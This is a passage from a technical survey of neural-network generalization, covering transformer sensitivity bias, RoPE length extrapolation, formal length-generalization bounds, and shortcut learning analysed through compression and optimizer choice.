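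A network that relies on such magnification is brittle. Hahn and Rofin consider a transformer with outputs of ±1 and add a tiny random change to its weights. On long enough inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least about s/n, where s is the sensitivity and n is the input length, apart from a correction that is small for wide networks. For parity, s/n is 1, the same as the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. So any such change to the weights, however small, ruins the network once inputs are long enough. For majority and for copying the first input, s/n shrinks to zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem does not imply this brittleness.

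Weight settings that compute sensitive functions therefore occupy very little of the space of possible weights, and are hard to find by chance or by gradient descent. The theorem describes that space but not the path training takes through it. It also covers only single-output encoders in the limit of long inputs.

Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on short sequences of 4 to 30 bits, then added small random noise to the weights. On parity, the damage from the noise grew steadily with sequence length. On three other tasks (majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean), the damage was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When a transformer learned parity on 25 bits, its sensitivity to weight noise rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero. A transformer that wrote out the running parity after each bit avoided the problem, even with about 300 bits, because each step depends on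 only two values.

In another experiment, they generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Over all inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger with fewer training examples. We can therefore predict that the network will treat neighbouring inputs as more alike than they are, but not which unseen inputs it will get wrong.

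### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

The preference for low sensitivity is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks. A random Boolean function changes its output on about half of all flips of a single input bit. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were mostly far less sensitive than that, and much less sensitive than LSTMs. With the small initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though transformers' was still somewhat lower. Part of the preference therefore exists before training, as Teney and colleagues found for smoothness.

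Sensitivity then rose during training. The researchers trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned increasingly sensitive functions until they fitted every label, and the transformers ended with lower sensitivity. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of reviews labelled as positive or negative, so the rise is not limited to artificial bit strings.

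This helps when the target is simple. With 10 percent of the training labels wrong, transformers still learned functions that depend on only a few bits almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

### When noisy inputs make the wrong function look best

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied errors in the inputs rather than the labels. They calculated each label from a clean string of bits, flipped each bit with some probability before giving the string to the network, and then tested whether the network was right on clean strings. Transformers usually succeeded on the majority of an odd number of bits, far more reliably than LSTMs, and they also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often. But they typically failed on random functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the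 best possible.

Training on noisy strings can lead a network to a function that is simpler than the target and wrong on clean strings. Suppose the network must predict the AND of three bits after each bit has flipped with probability 25 percent, and all clean strings are equally likely. If the network receives 111, the clean string was also 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The best guess is therefore 0 even for 111, so the most accurate function on noisy strings is the constant 0, which is wrong on the clean string 111. For parity, the noisy string's own parity is still the best guess, with 56 percent accuracy, so learning from noisy strings leads to the right function. The same is true for the majority of an odd number of bits.

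Peters and colleagues argue that the best function for noisy strings is rarely more sensitive than the true one, and that a preference for low sensitivity makes transformers settle on it. The AND example doesn't require this preference, because any method that does as well as possible on noisy strings will learn the constant function. The preference matters more when the two functions are almost equally accurate on noisy strings. The researchers built such cases, and transformers settled on the wrong function. But penalizing sensitive solutions helped them avoid it, which is surprising if a preference for low sensitivity had caused the error.

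### Noise stability

Sensitivity measures the effect of changing one input at a time, but Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose disturbing all the inputs at once. Noise stability is the average of f(X)·f(Y), where Y is a noisy copy of X and each input has correlation ρ with its copy. It equals the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by ρ to the power of its term's degree. With ρ = 0.9, noise stability is 0.86 for the majority of three bits and 0.00003 for the parity of 100 bits.

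High noise stability limits how much of a function can have high degree. At noise parameter ρ, the squared coefficients of degree T or above shrink by at least a fraction 1 − ρ^T. If the sum of all squared coefficients falls by only 2 percent at ρ = 0.9, then at most 0.02/(1 − 0.9¹⁵), or 2.5 percent, of the original sum can come from degree 15 or above.

Unlike sensitivity, this measure extends naturally to real-valued inputs, such as the vectors that represent words inside a language model. For GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, it gave limits on high-degree weight that were two to ten times lower than those from sensitivity. Haris and colleagues also measured how much each of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens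 were consistently the most influential.

These figures suggest that language models depend mostly on a few inputs and on low-degree combinations of them. However, the theory defines degree for inputs that follow a bell curve, and the vectors for ordinary text do not, so the limits cannot be applied to unseen combinations of words. When Haris and colleagues added a loss term that favours noise stability, networks needed about 35 percent less training to generalize on modular addition and sparse parity, and about 75 percent less on a next-token task.

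## Predicting behaviour on sequences longer than those in training

A transformer trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens will usually accept a text of 8,192, but it can fail on the longer text for two reasons. The numbers that mark each token's position may take values that never came up in training, or the network may have learned a rule that only works up to the trained length. Researchers predict the first problem from the frequencies in the position encoding, and the second from the kinds of rule that a transformer can apply at every length.

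### Rotary position encoding

An attention layer scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector, which belongs to the current token, and a key vector, which belongs to an earlier one. On its own, this score ignores word order. Most current language models add order through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It splits each query and key of d coordinates into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in the plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position m, pair n turns by mθ_n, where

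θ_n = b^(−2n/d), for n = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

and b is a constant called the base, often 10,000.

Suppose that, before turning, one pair points at angle α in the query and at angle β in the key, and both arrows have length 1. If the query is at position m and the key at position k, the dot product of the turned arrows is

cos(α − β + (m − k)θ_n).

The score therefore depends on the distance m − k but not on where in the text the two tokens are.

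With 128 coordinates and a base of 10,000, pair 0 completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, and pair 63 completes one about every 54,400. Over a training text of 4,096 tokens, pair 0 completes about 650 turns, while pair 63 turns only 27 degrees. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, pair 0 is at an angle close to ones it reached hundreds of times in training, but pair 63 is at 54 degrees, an angle it never reached.

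Low frequencies fail on longer texts, even though spectral bias makes them easier to learn. A slow rotation doesn't finish its first turn within the training length, so longer texts take it to angles that didn't occur in training. Fast rotations repeat within that length, so longer texts only bring back angles that did occur.

### The critical dimension

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, worked out how many coordinates are safe in this sense. Pair n completes a turn every 2π/θ_n = 2πb^(2n/d) tokens. It completes at least one turn within a training length L if

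2πb^(2n/d) ≤ L, or equivalently n ≤ (d/2) log_b(L/2π).

Since n starts at 0, the number of such pairs is the right-hand side rounded up (unless it is a whole number, which needs one more). Each pair has two coordinates, so the critical dimension is

d_crit = 2⌈(d/2) log_b(L/2π)⌉.

For LLaMA 2, a family of language models from Meta, d = 128, b = 10,000 and L = 4,096. L/2π is 651.9, its logarithm to base 10,000 is 0.7035, and 64 × 0.7035 = 45.03, which rounds up to 46 pairs, so the critical dimension is 92. The slowest pair that completes a turn within 4,096 tokens takes 4,080, and the next one takes 4,712. Longer texts therefore rotate the last 36 coordinates to angles that did not occur in training.

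The formula also predicts the maximum context length a model can handle after fine-tuning with a larger base β on texts of the original length. A larger base slows the rotations, so unfamiliar angles appear later in the text. Liu and colleagues put the limit at one full turn of the first pair beyond the critical dimension, which takes 2πβ^(d_crit/d) tokens. With β = 1,000,000, that is about 129,000 tokens. Handling 100,000 tokens should require a base of about 700,000, and in their experiments bases above 600,000 were enough.

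A smaller base should help for the opposite reason. With a base of 500, even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens, so every pair passes through all its angles in training. Fine-tuning with either a larger or a smaller base improved extrapolation, and the standard value of 10,000 was the worst. The two remedies also failed in different ways, as the perplexities below show for LLaMA 2 models fine-tuned on 16,000-token texts. Perplexity measures error in predicting the next token.

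| Text length (tokens) | Base 500 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 256,000 | 12.4 | 76.8 |
| 512,000 | 24.0 | 1,756 |
| 1 million | 51.3 | 4,915 |

The large base works better up to its limit and then fails abruptly. The small base has no such limit, but its errors grow steadily.

The best evidence that the slow pairs cause the failure is an experiment that removed them. Liu and colleagues deleted the last 36 coordinates of every query and key in LLaMA 2, then fine-tuned the trimmed model. It extrapolated beyond 20,000 tokens, much further than the full model did after the same fine-tuning.

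Low perplexity can be misleading because nearby text is often enough to predict the next token. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that a model whose base is too small can keep its perplexity low while losing the ability to retrieve information from far back, and derives a minimum base for each context length. The limit for larger bases isn't universal. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, points out that the evidence for it comes mainly from LLaMA 2, and that the training texts, the attention heads and the choice of test also affect how long a sequence a model can handle.

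### Clipping the slow rotations

If slow rotations cause the trouble, one can stop them. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) gradually reduced the slowest frequencies towards zero, so that the slowest pair doesn't turn at all. They started from Llama-3-8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a training length of 8,192 tokens. Its critical dimension is 70, so 29 of its 64 pairs don't complete a turn within that length. They trained it further on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. For longer texts they added YaRN, a common method that slows only the slow rotations further at test time. These are the average scores on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks such as summarization and question answering.

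| Text length (tokens) | Standard RoPE | Abrupt clipping | Gradual clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 58.1 |
| 64,000 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
| 128,000 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| 256,000 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 28.5 |

Gradual clipping roughly doubled the score at 256,000 tokens, as the theory of unseen angles would suggest. But it also helped at 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, where the angles were familiar. Li and colleagues have a second explanation that covers this. If queries and keys are random, a key that resembles the query scores higher on average than an unrelated key at the same distance Δ, by an amount proportional to

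cos(Δθ_0) + cos(Δθ_1) + … + cos(Δθ_63).

The sum is 64 at distance zero and falls with distance as more pairs turn, so the model gets worse at picking out relevant tokens far back. A pair that never turns contributes 1 at every distance.

Clipping 20 pairs also worked better than clipping at the critical dimension, which clips all 29 pairs that do not complete a turn within the original training length. The formula identifies roughly which pairs are at risk, but some of them are evidently still useful.

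### Periodic and learned rotations

*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) avoids position angles not seen in training altogether. Most layers of its small model can look back only 256 tokens, and their position angles repeat every 256 tokens. In the better of two versions, every pair of dimensions completes a whole number of turns per cycle, so the angles don't jump when the cycle restarts. The remaining layers have no position encoding. After training on 768-token sequences, this model had a perplexity of 7.2 on 16,000-token sequences, compared with 62.9 for standard RoPE and 20.7 for RoPE with YaRN. At that length, it also picked the right five-digit key out of eight candidates in at least 99 percent of trials, while standard RoPE was close to chance.

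It isn't clear why standard RoPE did so badly in this comparison. Huo and Li attribute the failure to positions the model had never seen, but RoPE's attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens, and a 256-token window contains no new distances. The experiment shows that the periodic design works at this scale, but its success can't come from avoiding unfamiliar relative angles.

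Another option is to learn the frequencies during training. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) did this for models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Training pushed the slowest rotations almost to zero, much as clipping does, which slightly improved predictions within the training length. On longer sequences, without further adjustment, the learned frequencies failed more sharply than standard RoPE.

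A single pair caused the collapse. In the largest model, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, this pair took about 4,170 tokens to complete a turn. Its contribution to the attention score followed half a wave, lowering the scores of distant tokens throughout the training length. Half a turn is about 2,085 tokens, so just past the training length the contribution changed sign and began to raise the scores of distant tokens. Slowing only this pair at test time prevented the collapse. In models trained on sequences of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the corresponding pair turned more slowly to match the longer sequences, taking about 9,500 and 18,100 tokens per turn. Gradient descent had set the frequency to suit the distances in the training data, and the loss did not penalise the pair's effect at longer distances.

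### Architectures and the memory a task needs

Even when the position angles are familiar, a network that has learned the wrong rule can still fail on longer sequences. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023) was the largest early test of whether such failures can be predicted. Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks need only a fixed amount of memory, while harder ones need a stack or a tape that can grow with the input.

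Grouping tasks by their level in the Chomsky hierarchy helped predict which architectures would work on longer inputs. Simple recurrent networks and transformers failed on tasks above the regular level. LSTMs could also do some tasks that require counting, but only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on tasks at the harder levels. On some tasks, certain architectures fitted the training examples perfectly but never generalized to longer inputs, however much data and training they got.

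The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to how transformers handle longer inputs. Parity is a regular task because it needs only one bit of memory. Recurrent networks tend to learn a version that works at any length, but transformers rarely learn one that works on long inputs. Predicting how transformers will behave requires a measure of difficulty that reflects how they compute.

### Programs that a transformer can run

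Universal approximation guarantees a suitable network for each bounded region, but that might be a different network for every input length. Length generalization requires one set of weights that works at every length. Zhou and colleagues give the example of counting from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the network should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. It can do this for any length by repeating the same step, which is to find the two numbers in the prompt, check the last number it wrote, and either add one or stop if it has reached the end.

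RASP-L is a small programming language for rules of this kind. A program can apply an operation to every symbol separately or, for each position, combine the values at earlier positions that meet some condition, as attention does. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can check whether one position comes before another or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. A transformer could represent such arithmetic for any one length, but probably not in a way that works for other lengths.

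Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can perform the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that is wrong on longer inputs. They tested this on seven tasks.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
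| Counting | Yes | Near perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 or more |
| Most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50 percent correct at 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copying, only two symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
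| Parity | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks are a particularly good test because they look alike. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original sequence for the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it. With only two symbols, that search finds many matches, so the network has to track exact positions.

Variety in the training data also mattered, as networks trained only on counting sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all. Zhou and colleagues also placed training examples at random points in the context so that the network learned every position vector it would need. This dealt with unseen positions separately, so the experiments mainly tested the rule the network had learned.

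### Making a hard task easy

A stronger test is to change the format of a task so that a short program can solve it, and see whether the network then generalizes. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put matching letters in front of corresponding digits, so the network no longer had to work out which digits belong together. They also had it write the answer backwards, starting with the last digit, so that each carry depended only on the digits just before it.

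They tested these networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000 for three digits. Most networks that wrote the answer backwards got these right once the training sums were longer than 40 digits. Those that wrote it in the usual order failed, even with the letters. A short program exists for the usual order too, but it is longer than the one for the reversed order. Networks using the usual order also generalized when the training data included more sums with long carries, which ruled out simpler but wrong programs.

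For parity, the researchers had the network write down the running result as it went, which also worked for Hahn and Rofin. All 20 networks trained this way on strings of up to 40 symbols got strings of 50 right. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't always help. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, writing the steps in a format that seems natural to people required a more complicated program than answering directly, and it made generalization worse.

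These experiments are evidence that the conjecture can predict new results as well as describe past ones. So is its correct prediction for the AND of 20 bits, where the minimum-degree rule fails. But applying it takes judgement. Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they couldn't write a short program for it, and someone else might find one. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable in general. The conjecture also doesn't predict how many symbols beyond the training length a network can handle.

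### A theorem about an idealized learner

To prove something like the conjecture, one needs a language with a precise mathematical definition. C-RASP is a relative of RASP-L that works by counting. At each position, a program can count how many earlier positions (including the current one) meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for checking brackets nested at most four deep. With a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, it checks that

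0 ≤ (number of a's) − (number of b's) ≤ 4

at every position, and that the two counts are equal at the end. C-RASP has no way to test whether a count of any size is odd, so it can't express parity.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each context length, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs up to half that length. Among the transformers that reproduce those outputs, it picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on large weights and complicated position information. The theorem covers tasks that a limit transformer can perform. A limit transformer has unlimited context, position vectors that repeat after a fixed period, and other position effects that reach back only a fixed distance. For any such task, once the context length exceeds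 some finite value, the transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs that fit in the context.

Limit transformers can perform every task that has a C-RASP program, so the theorem covers counting and comparing. The penalty limits the candidate transformers, and sufficiently long training inputs rule out the wrong ones. But the theorem doesn't specify how long those inputs must be, so it doesn't establish whether training on 1,000 symbols is enough.

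### How long the training sequences must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first such bounds for limit transformers with one or two layers. They argue that a short string can often stand in for a long one. Suppose a one-layer transformer spreads its attention evenly, so its output depends only on the proportions of the symbols. A million-symbol string that is 30 percent a's then gives the same output as a ten-symbol string with three a's. If two such transformers give the same output on every short string, they must also do so on the long ones.

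For one layer, they prove that agreement to within ε up to some length N guarantees agreement to within a constant multiple of ε at every length. Up to constants, N is the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position vectors, s is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the other position effects reach. Doubling the period multiplies the second term by 128. With 16 bits, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5. The first term ensures that attention settles entirely on the highest-scoring positions, which may happen much sooner in practice.

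For two layers, the sufficient training length N can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. For example, a training length of about (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to k² is enough for predicting the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the last k symbols.

In experiments, the error levelled off as the test strings got longer, and it levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer. In one task, the target was sin(ωz), where z depends on the proportions of two symbols. Larger values of ω led to higher errors, as expected, since short strings contain too few different proportions to show the shape of a fast wave. The experiments support the direction of each effect but don't test the exponents in the formula.

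The guarantee for average error also requires long and short strings to be statistically similar. If some symbols appear only in strings longer than 10,000, a network trained on shorter strings cannot learn how to handle them.

### Why no general bound exists

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that, for C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting, no algorithm can take a program's size and calculate a length such that correct behaviour up to that length guarantees correct behaviour at every length. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers if the precision inside attention can grow with the input.

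The proof encodes possible solutions to equations as strings. For x + y = z, a string can contain x copies of one symbol, y of another and z of a third, and a C-RASP program can check whether the counts satisfy the equation. Yang and colleagues show how to check multiplication as well, so for any polynomial equation in whole numbers there is a program that accepts a string only if its counts solve the equation. This program and one that rejects every string agree on all strings shorter than the one encoding the smallest solution. If the equation has no solution, they agree on all strings.

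Even a short equation can have a very large smallest solution. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive integers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A learner that had seen every string of up to a billion symbols would still have no evidence that the first program accepts any string. If we could compute a bound on the length of the shortest accepted string, we could decide whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution by testing all strings up to that bound. Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no method can decide this for every equation, so no such bound can be computed in general.

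This doesn't contradict the results of Izzo and colleagues, who allow an error of ε. At a fixed ε, a transformer with bounded weights can't distinguish 1,000,000 occurrences of a symbol from 1,000,001.

### Exponential bounds at fixed precision

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. A transformer whose numbers all have this limit can check whether a symbol has appeared before, but it can't compare arbitrarily large counts. Yang and colleagues prove that, for these transformers, a training length exponential in the size of the program is enough. This length is also necessary in the worst case, because some pairs of programs first differ on a string of exponential length.

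*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) added the number of training examples to the calculation. It studies fixed-precision transformers without position encoding and compares the trained network with one that performs the task correctly. As the two networks process a string, they move jointly through a series of stages and never return to an earlier one. If they can take at most C steps through these stages, then two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C symbols agree on every string.

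Now suppose training uses N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s. With high probability, the error rate at any greater length is at most

(s/(s − 1)) · B / (N · a(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the networks and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. Each success stands for a symbol that moves the pair to a new stage.

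With two symbols and C = 10, a(K) is 1/1,024 for K = 10, because every symbol has to be the right one, and 0.59 for K = 20. Doubling the length of the training strings from 10 to 20 therefore improves the bound as much as having 600 times as many strings. Doubling it again, to 40, raises a(K) to almost 1, which improves the bound only as much as having 1.7 times as many strings. For strings shorter than 10, there is no guarantee, however many there are. Experiments by Henry and colleagues supported the prediction that a few long strings can be better than many short ones.

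The bound on C is far too large to apply to a language model. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it and use whichever is smaller. For a model with 32 layers, 32,000 different tokens, 16-bit numbers and 64 coordinates per attention head, both exceed 10^100. A much smaller C might be enough for a particular task, but we can't tell from the theorem.

### What the theorems leave out about gradient descent

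None of these theorems describes a network that learns by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to some length and fits them all perfectly. For two symbols and a maximum length of 50, that means about two quadrillion strings. Huang and colleagues assume a learner that nearly minimises a particular penalty. One of the learners that Henry and colleagues study draws weights at random until they fit all the training examples. This learner may be closer to practice, because it favours functions that many weight settings produce, as trained networks seem to. But the result of gradient descent also depends on the starting weights and the order in which the network learns.

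Yang and colleagues argue that if even a perfect learner needs very long strings, gradient descent on limited data should find the task harder still. This holds for guarantees that cover every task in a class, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will fail on a given task. A network may learn the correct rule from short strings because that rule is simple for it, even though a complicated rule also fits those strings. The counting networks did this when they generalized from 50 to 100.

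The positive results don't guarantee that a trained language model will work on longer sequences either. A correct C-RASP program shows that some set of weights would work at every length, but training may not find those weights. The theorems also don't cover rotary encoding as language models use it, so a network could learn a suitable rule and still fail when its slow rotations reach angles that didn't occur in training.

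The theorems also cannot explain differences between training runs. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to write out running parity on strings of up to 30 symbols, some networks were perfect at length 50 and others were not. Every run used the same task, architecture and training distribution, so a forecast based only on those three would have been the same for every network.

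## When the simplest fit is a shortcut that fails under shift

A network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can get most of them right from the background alone. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, which is easier to learn than the shapes of beaks and feet. But a network that relies on the background labels new photographs of ducks on lawns as landbirds. Researchers call a feature like the background a shortcut because it predicts the answer in training but not after the data change.

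Spectral bias causes a different kind of error, a poor fit to the rapidly varying part of the target. Longer training or more closely spaced examples can improve that fit. The waterbird network, however, has accurately learned the wrong function, so its accuracy on held-out photographs doesn't reveal the error.

More data helps only if it contains exceptions to the shortcut. If every waterbird in training is on water, background and shape fit equally well, and no amount of data from that distribution can distinguish them. Minimum-degree solutions also arise because some combinations never occur in training. If some of the birds are on the unusual background, shape fits the data better, and the question is how many photographs a network needs before it switches to shape.

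### The cheapest description of the labels

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this question by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the photographs. We first send a model p, which gives a probability for each possible label, and then use it to encode the actual labels. An efficient code spends −log₂ p(y|x) bits on label y for photograph x. That is 0.15 bits if the model gave the correct label a probability of 90 percent, and 3.3 bits if it gave it 10 percent. The total cost is

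L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. Part of the second term is unavoidable randomness in the labels, which costs the same under every model. Averaged over training sets of N examples, the best choice is therefore the model with the smallest value of

L(p) + N·D(p).

D(p) is the excess coding cost, or the average number of extra bits per label from using p instead of the true probabilities.

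Suppose the background matches the bird in 90 percent of the training photographs, while the bird's shape always gives the right label. The background model has an excess loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per label, and the shape model has none. Suppose also that the background model takes 200 bits to describe and the shape model takes 5,000.

| Photographs | Background model | Shape model |
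|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 2,545 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,890 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 9,580 bits | 5,000 bits |

The two description lengths are equal when 200 + 0.469N = 5,000, at about 10,200 photographs. A learner that minimises total description length would use the background with 5,000 photographs and the shape with 20,000. If the usual backgrounds then reversed, its accuracy would be 10 percent using the background and 100 percent using the shape.

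### Too little data and too much

The same calculation gives a general lower limit on the data, below which the shortcut wins:

N_min = (L_shape − L_background) / (D_background − D_shape).

A more reliable shortcut raises this limit. If the background matched the bird in 99 percent of the photographs, the shortcut would need only 0.081 extra bits per photograph, and the switch would come at about 59,000 photographs. If it matched in 75 percent, the switch would come at about 5,900. Collecting photographs from more varied places can therefore work as well as collecting many more of them.

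There can also be an upper limit. Suppose 2 percent of the photographs come from volunteers who always swap the two labels, and that each volunteer's camera leaves a faint mark on the image. The shape model now gets 2 percent of the recorded labels wrong, at a cost of 0.141 bits per label. A model that also recognises the marks can reproduce every swap and has no excess cost, but it has to store many marks, so suppose its description takes 25,000 bits. It becomes the cheapest model above

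N_max = (L_marks − L_shape) / (D_shape − D_marks) = 20,000 / 0.141,

or about 141,000 photographs. Beyond that point the learner copies the volunteers' mistakes, and it will be wrong about their photographs once they learn to tell the birds apart. If the background still matches 90 percent of the recorded labels, the lower limit rises to about 14,600. The shape model is the cheapest only between the two limits.

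This range can be empty. If the model with the marks took only 6,000 bits, the upper limit would be about 7,100, which is below the lower limit, and the learner would switch from using the background to using the marks without ever relying on shape alone. So more data can make a network more or less robust, depending on which competing features are available and how complicated they are. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could sometimes keep a network from learning unreliable cues.

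### Predicting the switch on coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Each image came from one of two environments. In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the second the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels. A network that had memorised the watermark patterns could use them to identify the environment.

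In the test of the lower limit, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75 percent of the time, while the digit's shape always did. In the test of the upper limit, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and 15 percent of the labels were wrong. Since the colours matched the recorded labels, a network that used the watermark to identify the environment could predict the recorded label from the colour. This required memorising 100 patterns.

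No general method can compute the shortest description of a model, so the researchers estimated it from how quickly a network learns. By this measure, a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender uses it to encode the first block of labels, both sides train on those labels, and the sender encodes the next block with the improved network. The early labels take more bits than they would with the final network, and the total excess is the estimate of L(p). If each label takes 1 bit for the first 100, 0.5 for the next 400 and 0.1 from then on, the estimate is 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250 bits.

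The researchers measured this for each feature using data in which they had shuffled all the others. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough representation of a digit's shape is simpler than a precise one. Then they trained new networks on the original mixture. To find which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy.

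The networks switched from colour to shape in the first test and from shape to watermark in the second, at close to the predicted dataset sizes. Across many versions of the task, with varying amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The main discrepancy was that real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their candidate models, which each use only one type of feature and so exclude mixtures.

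This is a forecast of behaviour under shift, because computing the switching point requires no data from after the shift. It does require a list of the competing features and a way to shuffle each one independently, which is easy for coloured digits but hard for features such as a bird's beak and feathers. The theory also relies on measured learning speeds, so it predicts which feature will dominate but does not explain why some features are easier to learn than others.

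### Changing the optimizer changes what is simple

How easily a network learns a feature depends partly on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied a fast optimizer that developers have used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. For each weight matrix W, one can write the gradient as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of each. Ordinary gradient descent moves W in proportion to G. Muon aims to set all the strengths to 1:

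W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

If the gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, gradient descent moves a hundred times as fast in the first, while Muon moves equally fast in both.

In two-layer networks without activation functions, gradient descent starting from small weights learns patterns one after another, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same time and finishes each in time proportional to √s. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it in a quarter of the time the weaker one takes, while the simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn it as the weaker one.

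To test how this affects shortcuts, the researchers added one pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that gave away the digit. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, relied on the digit's shape for much longer than networks trained with Muon. The Muon networks began using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. On images without the pixel, the SGD networks therefore reached a higher peak accuracy when the training pixel was faint. When it was bright, the Muon networks reached the higher peak, because the pixel was now the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. The pixel's strength in the data mattered for SGD, as well as how simple the rule might seem to a person. Finding the peak, in order to stop training there, would require some images without the pixel.

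Muon also did worse than SGD on two tasks where the training examples share a structure. In one, a network without activation functions had to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats after seeing 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD handled all 49, while the one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the 14 it had seen but did poorly on the others. In the other, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Neither saw steps of −2 in training. The transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well on them as on steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly.

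These tasks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with plain SGD. Still, anyone who bases a forecast on simplicity has to state which optimizer they assume, since the same architecture trained on the same data can learn different rules under different optimizers.

### A simple cue that is partly right

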